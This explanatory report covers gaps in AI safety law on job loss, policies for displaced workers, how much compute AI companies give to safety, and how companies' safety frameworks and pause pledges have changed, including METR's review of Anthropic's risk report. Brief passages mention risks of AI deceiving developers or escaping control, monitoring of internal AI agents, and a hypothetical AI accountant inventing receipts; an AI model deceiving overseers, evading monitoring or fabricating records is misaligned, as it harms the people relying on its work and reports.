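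Trump said a committee of about ten people would watch over the accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories also wrote that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. If Congress did that without changing them, the law wouldn't cover job loss either. Such a law doesn't look imminent. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Congress is at an impasse, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson thinks advances in the technology have made an earlier set of legislative proposals obsolete.

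| Document | Legal force | Main harms covered | Job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Binding | Mass casualties or huge property damage from weapons, serious crimes by AI, or loss of control | Not covered |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but helps companies comply with a binding law | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, other large-scale risks | Possible, if a company identifies it as a risk |
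| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Catastrophic risk, theft of models, loss of control, deception of developers | Not among the critical incidents |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, unintended hacking | Not mentioned |

Amodei is the executive best known for warning about unemployment from AI, but his plan for regulation would also keep job loss out of safety law. He wants the government to be able to block a model that presents unacceptable risks, but only in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes those dangers worse. He covers job loss in a separate chapter and proposes different tools for it.

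He doesn't explain that choice directly, but there is a decent case for it. He wants safeguards against political favouritism even for the four risks on his list. A power to block software because it threatens jobs would be far easier to abuse, since nearly every industry could ask for protection from a better competitor. The arrangement's weakness is that its two halves depend on different politicians doing different things. Congress could adopt the safety half, ignore the economic half, and tell voters it had dealt with AI.

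### Plans for displaced workers

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Most of the main proposals are buffers for people's incomes or steers for employers. Brakes on automation are less common and are usually proposed for later.

Anthropic's framework has all of these, arranged by how high American unemployment goes:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
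|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for every American, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for employers who move staff into new roles |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, help for the worst-hit industries, payments to people whose benefits have run out, possible limits on the pace of displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, new taxes, public investment in jobs such as care |

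Wage insurance temporarily covers part of the pay cut when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. If a clerk on $50,000 lost her job and found another at $36,000, a scheme that covered half the difference would pay her $7,000 a year, so she could take the new job without absorbing the full cut at once. Anthropic reports American evidence that such schemes get people back to work and pay for themselves, but says that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

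The investment accounts would hold shares, including shares in AI companies, so that people gain when those companies do. They need to start early because returns build up slowly. At 7% a year, $1,000 becomes about $1,400 after five years and almost $3,900 after twenty. A clerk who loses her job in 2028 would get very little from an account opened in 2026, and Anthropic says the accounts wouldn't help with job losses in the near term.

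The national unemployment rate is a convenient trigger because governments already measure it every month, but young people who can't get a first job barely affect it. Several of the proposals for 5% unemployment wouldn't help them either. Someone who has never had a job can't claim insurance against a lower wage, and a tax credit for retaining staff might encourage an office to keep its clerks and hire nobody. Anthropic proposes payments for new jobseekers who can't find work, but only at around 10% unemployment. Tying those payments to youth hiring would make more sense.

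The framework also leaves a wide gap near the top of its scale. It doesn't make clear whether 18% unemployment, which would be a disaster, calls for the second set of proposals or the third. For comparison, American unemployment reached about 10% in 2009, nearly 15% in April 2020 and around 25% in the Great Depression.

How fast job losses arrive may matter more than their total. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, reports that even the sceptic Daron Acemoglu thinks AI is likely to displace 10% of jobs within a decade. Spread evenly, that would be 1% a year, which the existing system could probably absorb, since American employers already lay off or dismiss roughly 1% of their workers every month. But AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. If so,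 benefits offices could face years of displacement within a few months. During the pandemic, many states ran unemployment insurance on old computer systems that couldn't cope, and they took months to pay emergency extensions.

Modernising those systems would help whatever happens with AI. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. This is convincing for measures that do some good under any forecast, but less so for measures that could backfire. Anthropic warns that some policies suited to a temporary shock would make a permanent one worse, by tying people's incomes more closely to jobs that are disappearing. A government that adopts every policy at once may therefore have to reverse some of them.

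Better records would help governments tell the two situations apart. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large employers report the jobs they cut or decided not to fill because of AI. Including unfilled jobs is sensible, because most of the apparent effect has come through reduced hiring. But the figures would depend on employers' explanations of their own decisions. In 2025 New York added a box to its mass-layoff notices for employers to tick if automation was a cause. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that none of about 160 companies had ticked it. AI may not have caused any of those layoffs, but employers also had little to gain by saying it had.

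### A job or a dividend?

Politicians who think AI companies should pay something disagree about what the public should get for the money. Gene Sperling, a former chief economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, argues that the goal should be full employment rather than an "AI dividend". Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, has proposed such a dividend, which Transformer compares to a universal basic income. Senator Bernie Sanders wants an AI wealth fund.

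Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August 2026 to fund jobs in construction, child care and elder care. The bill would tax AI developers on either their revenue or their tokens, whichever tax is higher. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or produces, so the token tax would rise as people used AI more. If a developer had released a model for anyone to run, the company running it would pay instead.

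Transformer calls the token tax a messaging bill that nobody expects this Congress to pass, and notes that broader taxes on income or consumption might work better. A tax on tokens would be poorly targeted, because a hospital that used AI to help its nurses would pay the same per token as an accounting group that used it to replace its clerks. But limiting the tax to AI that displaces workers would require somebody to decide, office by office, which uses qualify.

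Whether public jobs or dividends are better depends partly on what AI will be able to do. If care and building work still need many people in ten years, the government can pay for work that communities need, and people get the status that comes with a job. If AI and robots can do most of that work too, public jobs start to resemble a dividend that people must show up to work to receive. A dividend is also simpler to pay and reaches people who can't work. Amodei thinks that meaning and purpose matter more than money in the end, but that policy can't provide them directly and can only give people time to work them out. Casar's plan relies on policy being able to do more than that. Nobody has to settle this yet, since public jobs in elder care would be worth having even if AI displaced few people.

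### Who should carry the duty?

One argument for taxing AI developers is that they profit when AI displaces workers. Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share, and that AI companies with transformative returns would have an obligation to ensure that others share in them. There are also only a few large developers, so a government can tax them more easily than it can inspect every office that uses AI. But employers decide who loses a job. Two offices might buy the same AI accounting software, and one might dismiss its clerks while the other gives them more clients. If the developer pays the same tax in both cases, the tax raises money but gives neither office a reason to keep its clerks.

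Wang and Wu put more of the duty on employers, who decide whether to replace workers with AI. They suggest exploring a social security levy on firms that do so on a large scale, to pay for unemployment support, training and pensions. They would base the levy on changes in profits, value added and total wages rather than on the number of AI agents, since a firm could use one agent or a thousand for the same work. They would also reward firms that create jobs or move staff into new ones.

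This levy is better targeted than a tax on tokens, but it might miss companies that use AI instead of hiring. An old accounting group that replaces 1,000 clerks would pay, while a new competitor that never hired a clerk might pay nothing and could then take the old group's customers. Employers might also hesitate to hire if they would owe money later for having fewer staff. Charging employers for people they never hired is much harder than designing compensation for people who lose jobs.

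Governments could start by changing the tax incentives they give employers. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, whose proposals Anthropic included in a collection of outside ideas, points out that American firms can deduct the full cost of an AI system from their taxable income immediately, but face limits on deducting the cost of training workers. She proposes letting them deduct the cost of all job-related training immediately too. An office could still replace its clerks with AI, but the tax system would no longer favour that over retraining them.

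Anthropic argues that any firm that slowed job displacement on its own would lose its market to the others. It would therefore support rules on the pace of displacement that applied to every firm, once disruption reached the level of a severe recession. These rules would limit how quickly employers replace people, whereas the pacing Amodei called for in September would limit how quickly AI improves. Anthropic leaves the details open, and they would be difficult to work out. For example, an inspector would have to distinguish an office that cut clerks because AI replaced them from one that cut them because it had lost half its clients.

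Most of the work of responding to job loss seems to fall to the state, because only the state can tax everyone and support people regardless of who employed them. Anthropic's summary says that voluntary action by companies is no substitute for a government response. That is right, though it is also convenient for a company that would otherwise face demands to do more.

American governments tax wages more heavily than investment income, so if AI moves income from workers to owners, tax revenue could shrink as a share of the economy just as more people need support. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines how different combinations of faster growth, inequality and job displacement would affect federal debt. Even with mass displacement, a government would have plenty it could tax if the economy were booming, but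 it might have to borrow to pay for benefits if the economy were weak.

A sensible division would ask developers, employers and the state for what each can provide. Developers would supply usage data and taxes, employers would give notice and retraining, and the state would provide income and public jobs. But this would work only within one country. If an American company sells its AI accountant in Manila, the clerks it replaces there would get nothing from Casar's tax. Anthropic notes that only 52% of the world's people have any social protection, and its detailed proposals, like nearly all the others, are for the United States.

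## What share of their resources do AI companies give to safety?

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic gives a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, which nobody outside the company could check at the time. A few days later, Anthropic reported that safety work had used about 6% of its research compute during one week in July. That figure covers only part of those efforts. The other frontier AI companies don't appear to have published an equivalent figure, so comparisons between companies rely on rougher evidence.

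Outsiders have tried to measure how much of AI companies' compute, staff and published research goes to safety. Safety researchers need chips to run experiments on large models, companies need people to design those experiments, and other companies can learn from the results only if somebody publishes them. But any one of these measures can be misleading. A company might hire 200 safety researchers and refuse them chips, or it might publish everything they write while keeping most of its other research secret, which would make safety's share of its research look larger than it is.

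### Anthropic's 6%

The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published September 17, 2026. The company wants frontier developers to report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute. It chose compute partly because outsiders could check it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An auditor can count chips and read the logs of what ran on them, but would find researchers' attention harder to measure.

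Anthropic defined safety work narrowly. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company left out work that makes models both safer and more capable. It also left out the compute for safety classifiers, programs that look for dangerous requests and answers while customers use a model. Anthropic therefore calls 6% a conservative estimate. It adds that safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute doesn't measure the overall effort on safety.

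Safety could get a much smaller share of a company's compute than of its researchers. Suppose a company splits its researchers equally between safety and making models more capable, and each capabilities researcher uses 16 times as much compute as each safety researcher. Safety would then get half the people and about 6% of the compute. That figure would be the same whether the safety researchers had all the compute they wanted or had asked for far more and been turned down by their managers. An outsider would need to know what they asked for to tell the two cases apart.

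Sources disagree about what a second number, 12%, measures. IT之家 reports that safety took about 12% of the compute for AI research driven by AI itself, as does Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a detailed Korean summary. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead reports that AI-driven research used 12% of all research compute.

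The first reading is probably right, since two separate summaries support it and Park goes through the measurements at length. If so, AI-driven research can't have used much more than half of Anthropic's research compute. Safety got 6 of every 100 units in total, and 12% of anything above 50 units would be more than 6. Safety's share of the remaining research must also have been lower than 6%. For example, if AI-driven research used 25 units, safety got 3 of those and 3 of the other 75, or 4% of the remainder.

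The measurement covers only July 13 to 20. A large training run can occupy a big part of a company's chips for weeks, so safety's share would look smaller during a run than between runs. Regular reports would solve this problem. Anthropic says it hopes to keep publishing the data and plans to let outside evaluators check it. Park notes that a proper check would require Anthropic to publish its categories and someone to repeat the classification on a random sample of the work.

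### What 6% comes to in dollars

*The finances of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If half of that paid for research and the rest for serving customers, research would have cost about $5 billion. Assuming the July week was typical of the quarter, 6% of that would be about $300 million, or $1.2 billion a year.

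The assumption that half went to research is only a guess, and the answer depends on it:

| Share of compute spending that goes to research | Research compute in the quarter | Safety, at 6% | Safety as a share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $4 billion | $240 million | 2.4% |
| 50% | $5 billion | $300 million | 3.0% |
| 60% | $6 billion | $360 million | 3.6% |
| 80% | $8 billion | $480 million | 4.8% |

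Earlier figures suggest that research's true share of compute spending could be higher than half. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025, so research took about 60%. It calls these estimates somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports of the company's finances. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that publish accounts, spent about 79% and 95% of their compute budgets on research in parts of 2025, but they had few paying customers. Anthropic has gained many more customers since 2025, which would lower its research share.

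Changing the denominator matters even more. Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion. If safety also used 6% of research compute that year, it cost about $246 million, or 2.5% of total expenses. That excludes salaries. Staff and other costs came to about $2.9 billion, and if a quarter of that went to safety, the total was about $970 million, or 10% of expenses. So someone could put Anthropic's safety spending at 2.5%, 6% or 10%, depending on which costs they counted and what they divided them by.

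A small share can also be a lot of money. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI, so $300 million in one quarter would be more than two thirds of that total. This is reassuring if safety research has a roughly fixed cost, but less so if the problem gets harder as models improve, since spending on better models has grown just as fast.

### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led it. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort.

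People often shorten this to a promise of 20% of OpenAI's compute, which would have been far more generous. The promise covered only 20% of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, and the company has far more now. Epoch AI says OpenAI's compute spending roughly triples every year. If its compute grew at the same rate, the promised amount would have been about 7% of the total after one year, 2% after two and less than 1% by July 2026. OpenAI also didn't say whether the team would get the whole amount every year or a quarter of it each year for four years.

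The team seems not to have received even that. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it 20%. Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. Sutskever left at about the same time. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved the remaining members into other research groups.

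*Fortune*'s sources were anonymous, but Leike made a similar complaint under his own name, and he was the person best placed to know. He said his team wanted more compute than it got, which also weakens the idea that safety research gets little compute because it needs little.

OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing what the team received, but it published neither that nor a schedule. Outsiders learned about the shortfall only because people left and talked. Although this promise was easier than most to state as a number, outsiders had almost no way to check it.

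### What the companies publish now

OpenAI doesn't appear to publish the share of its compute, staff or budget that currently goes to safety. Some of its announcements give sums of money instead. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, promised a combined $25 billion for medical research and "AI resilience", but did not say then how it would divide the money. Even an exact sum for AI resilience wouldn't show what share of OpenAI's own research goes to safety.

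Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to publish a safety share either. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, report their total investment to shareholders in detail but don't list safety separately. The public record doesn't show whether Google DeepMind's share is above or below Anthropic's 6%, and the lack of a number isn't evidence that the share is small.

The missing figures could represent a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. At that scale, shifting one percent of OpenAI's compute between safety and other work would have moved at least 0.1% of the world's total.

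In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland of the AI Futures Project proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland sees this mainly as a first step towards pacing, since nobody can enforce a limit on research compute without knowing how much a company uses. The reports would also end most of the guesswork about how much compute goes to each use.

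### Counting people

Public information about staff is even patchier. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. Google DeepMind's safety and alignment researchers wrote the same month that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. These numbers can't be compared because Kokotajlo was estimating a headcount, while the DeepMind researchers gave growth rates without the size of the team.

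Companies also define safety teams differently. One may include the engineers who stop hackers from stealing a model, the lawyers who write its policies and the staff who ban fraudsters, while another counts only alignment researchers. Reorganisations can make headcounts misleading too. When OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, the team's headcount dropped to zero, although some of its members continued safety work elsewhere in the company. A reorganisation could also hide a real cut if people kept "safety" in their job titles but worked on products.

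AI agents are making headcounts less informative. In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, IT之家 reports. Park adds that about 30,000 agents were working at once on just one of the company's internal platforms. A safety or capabilities researcher who directs hundreds of agents can run experiments that once needed a department, so one side could do ten times as much work as the other even if the ratio of people stayed the same.

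Overseeing those agents also takes few people. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week for a closer look, and about 50 of the most serious go to a human reviewer. A few employees could read 50 records in a week, but the size of the team doesn't show whether safety requires them to read many more, such as 5,000.

### Counting papers

Published research is the easiest of the three to count, and probably the most misleading. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, up to 2025. Finke gave the titles to a Google language model, which estimated how likely each was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He then estimated how each company's safety share had changed over time.

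Anthropic's share fell steadily, which Finke had not expected from the company best known for safety. OpenAI's share rose, and DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke concluded that someone judging Anthropic and OpenAI only by their recent output might rank them equally. He was cautious about this because the three companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did.

Readers soon found problems. One pointed out that Anthropic posts much of its safety research on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program had not searched. Finke agreed to add it. The omission might explain some of Anthropic's decline, if more of its safety work had moved to that site. Another reader said that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its language models, which makes its safety share look smaller.

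A more basic problem is that companies often share safety research but rarely publish what makes their best models better, because competitors would copy it. Suppose a company runs 100 safety projects and 900 capabilities projects in a year, and publishes 60 of the safety projects and 45 of the capabilities projects. Safety would be 10% of its research but 57% of its publications. If the company then published less of its capabilities research, safety's share of its publications would rise without any new safety work.

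Counts for the whole field avoid some of this, because universities publish most of their work. In 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2% of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022 were about safety. This doesn't mean AI companies give safety 2% of their resources, and the count ends around the time ChatGPT came out. It does make Anthropic's 6% look less strange, though that figure is a share of compute rather than articles.

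### Which work counts as safety?

All of these measures require somebody to decide which work counts as safety work, and much safety work also makes models easier to sell. In 2022 OpenAI trained a language model to follow instructions by having people rate its answers, and presented this as alignment research. People preferred the answers of a small version to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times bigger. The same technique made the model more obedient and far more useful, and OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT.

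The AI accountant raises the same difficulty. A company that spends a year teaching it not to invent receipts could fairly call that work either safety research or product development.

Suppose a company uses 6 of every 100 units of its resources for work that only improves safety, 14 for work that improves both safety and capability, and 80 for work that only improves capability. Its safety share is 6% if it leaves out the mixed work, as Anthropic did, 13% if it counts half of that work, and 20% if it counts all of it. The company could more than triple its reported share just by counting the mixed work as safety.

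A good argument for a strict rule is that companies have commercial reasons to do the mixed work anyway, so safety work that brings in no customers is better evidence of what a company is willing to give up. But a client whose books are correct benefits just as much whether the company fixed its software out of conscience or to sell more of it. Mixed work should therefore count when measuring how much harm a company prevents, but not when measuring how much it sacrifices for safety.

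Proposals for pacing AI need a rule for what counts as capabilities work that companies can't easily get around. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count anything that helps capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than let a company relabel work that speeds up AI. They point out that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but this would leave companies no room to use spare compute for safety. Projects that use very little compute hardly matter to them, because the aim is to limit the growth of AI, not to credit companies for good intentions.

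That makes sense for a limit on capabilities, but as a measure of attention to safety, it could encourage a company that wanted a better score to favour research with no practical use in its products, because only that research would count. Making the AI accountant more honest would lower the company's score.

Auditors might not be able to measure the safety share very precisely either. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error in a company's report to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat. If they mean 6% of all its compute, the error could be as large as the whole share Anthropic gives to safety research. An audit that accurate could still show whether capabilities research took 60% of compute or 20%, which is what pacing requires, but it would be much less useful for showing whether safety got 3% or 6%.

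Even a perfect count would not distinguish brilliant projects from useless ones. A commenter on Finke's post thought that none of the companies' safety work could prevent human extinction, and that the world would be slightly safer if they had no safety teams, because lobbying to shut the companies down would be easier. On that view, it doesn't matter whether the share is 6% or 60%, though few people in the field would go that far.

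### Is research on jobs in any of these figures?

Anthropic studies what AI does to jobs. "Economic diffusion" is one of four areas on the Anthropic Institute's research agenda, and the economist Anton Korinek joined Anthropic's Economic Research team to study how AI could transform the economy. But economic research doesn't appear in the published summaries of the 6% figure, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic counted it as safety.

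Counting research on jobs as safety research would barely change the 6% share of compute, even if Anthropic tripled that research. An economist who looks for patterns in records of what people ask Claude to do needs far fewer chips than a researcher who trains a new model. The difference would be much clearer in dollars. Anthropic has promised $200 million for economic research, which is two thirds of the $300 million that safety research might use in compute in a single quarter, if half of the company's compute spending goes to research.

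Some economic research might influence how models are trained. Zoë Hitzig, who previously studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, joined Anthropic to connect its economics work to the training and development of models. If her work led Anthropic to train Claude to help bookkeepers with their ledgers rather than replace them, Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count that work as AI safety research, though people who define safety more narrowly would not.

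Research on jobs could make a company look less interested in safety in Finke's count. He classified every title as either safety or not safety, and a paper about hiring in accounting firms would probably have counted as not safety. Anthropic began publishing its Economic Index in 2025, so reports about people losing work may explain some of the decline that surprised Finke.

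## Have AI companies kept their safety promises, and how are they graded?

AI companies' safety frameworks set out what they would do if their newest model turned out to be dangerous. The companies promise to test for certain abilities and act on what they find. Anthropic has kept several of the promises in its framework, but in February 2026 it withdrew the most demanding one, which was to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped similar pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies.

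### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. The basic idea is an if-then commitment. If a model has a dangerous ability, the company has to protect against it before going further. Anthropic's work on biological weapons shows the four steps:

1. The company describes the dangerous ability in advance, as a capability threshold. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
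2. Staff test new models for that ability. They can quiz a model on biology, which is quick, or support a much slower trial in a real laboratory.
3. If a model may have crossed the threshold, the company adds safeguards. Anthropic screens questions and answers for dangerous content, pays outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protects the model more tightly against theft.
4. Someone senior decides whether to go ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision.

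Anthropic has followed this procedure at least once when it could have argued that it didn't have to. In May 2025 it turned on stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says that when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it added the safeguards as a precaution. It also says it developed better filters to comply, so by its own account the promise changed what the company did.

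Testing is the weak step because it may not show whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low. But a model that passes a written test may still be little help to a novice in a lab, so the company can't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials might settle the matter, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity", and a company can spend a year in it without being sure whether its model has crossed the threshold.

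### The promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The commitment covered releasing models as well as developing them, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

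Anthropic loosened parts of the policy in October 2024 but kept this commitment. It stopped fixing its tests in advance and lengthened the gap between full assessments from three months to six. It tightened one requirement by having staff make a positive case that a model was well short of a threshold, which is harder than running a set of tests and finding nothing.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the general commitment with narrower ones that apply to "highly capable" models, which it defined as those able to produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

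| If Anthropic can't show that catastrophic risk is contained, and... | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Pause | Delay until it can, or until its lead is gone |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until its own safeguards match theirs |
| A competitor with weak safeguards is close behind | Pause | No promise to delay |

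The last row probably describes the real world best. The commitments in the other two rows apply only if Anthropic has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, who don't publish what their unreleased models can do. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic still makes some unconditional promises. It says it will maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever anyone else does. It will also publish a risk report every three to six months. If a report justifies going ahead by pointing to the risks that competitors create anyway, Anthropic's board and an oversight trust must both approve it. About once a year, an outside firm will check whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

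### Why Anthropic changed it, and what critics say

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is that one company can't control the total risk. It argues that if it stopped development while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

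Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead the evidence was ambiguous and American politics turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards it had sketched for later models may also be impossible for a private company. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security good enough to stop the best-equipped national spy agencies as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but that this would have gone against the point of the policy. It deserves some credit for not doing this, because hardly anyone outside the company would have noticed.

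The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. He says some of them now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless, and many expect Anthropic to make some effort, but nothing that would interfere much with its business.

"Broke" is a little too strong, because Anthropic rewrote the policy before it reached the levels where it expected to be unable to comply. Whether withdrawing a promise early is much better than breaking it depends on what the promise was for. If it stated what the company thought sensible in 2023, then changing it in 2026 is fine. But people valued the pledge because they expected the temptation to carry on to be strongest just when stopping mattered most. One of Anthropic's board members wrote that the new policy avoids "tying [ourselves] to the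 mast". Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens, and this worked only because he couldn't untie himself. The original pledge didn't bind Anthropic in that way, since its board could always change it.

Another problem with the argument about competitors is that every company can use it. Companies that each promise to be careful if the others are careful may all end up waiting for one another. Anthropic's conditional commitments could still help if governments or auditors gave each company reliable information about the others.

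Anthropic replaced the pause mostly with promises of disclosure, and its record on those is better. It published risk reports on schedule in February and August 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August report, Mowshowitz said he had been wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because the company revealed a lot of information it didn't have to, some of it alarming. Promises to publish are also easy to check, whereas outsiders learned what had become of OpenAI's 20% compute pledge only through resignations and leaks.

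But Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July, according to the changelog in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Mowshowitz noticed that the definitions of some thresholds had changed by August. The threshold for new kinds of biological weapon had narrowed to cover only models that stand in for scarce human experts. He now takes such documents "seriously" but not "literally". He would expect the company to adjust a threshold if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and to act on a plainly dangerous model even if it technically fell short. His view is fairly generous to the people involved, and it implies that the written rules do little to constrain them.

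### The same change at other companies

The AI Safety Index says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to stop on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, and that some now make the decision depend on competitors. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can also overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group, a power the Future of Life Institute wants removed.

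Google DeepMind and Meta have both expanded their frameworks but weakened their promises to stop. Google DeepMind's framework now also covers the use of models inside the company, but the reviewers couldn't work out which internal body, if any, could halt a release against the executives' wishes. Meta has published more detail on how it identifies risks and added provisions on loss of control, but no mechanism for auditing them.

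xAI is missing the last of the four steps altogether. It has thresholds, but the reviewers found no procedure connecting a breach to a decision about release.

### METR's check on Anthropic's risk report

The most thorough outside check on any of these promises came in November 2026 from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. It was about the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which could make progress too fast for people to manage.

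By July 2026, Anthropic had defined this threshold by the overall pace of progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic must observe or expect its models to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate they reached before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the reason.

In its public report that August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was a speed-up of just under two times (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this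 factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In most contexts, the difference between 1.97 and 2 doesn't matter, and nobody measures the speed of research to within 2%. But because the threshold was two, a reader who saw "not yet by a factor of 2" would reasonably picture something well below it, such as 1.5, and conclude that there was time to spare. Anthropic's statement was probably true, but it left people with the wrong impression. There is no sign that Anthropic tried to hide this from METR, which learned about the doubt from the company's own report.

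METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered the February report, had made a related objection that Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. By autumn, AI seemed to be speeding up research in this way.

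METR also made its own estimate, and most of its team concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. On benchmark scores alone, the main analysis gave 1.9 times, but different assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The team subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase.

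This is another zone of ambiguity, because a rule that depends on whether a number is above or below two doesn't work well when the experts' range runs from 1.3 to 3. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on this assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In early November, the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

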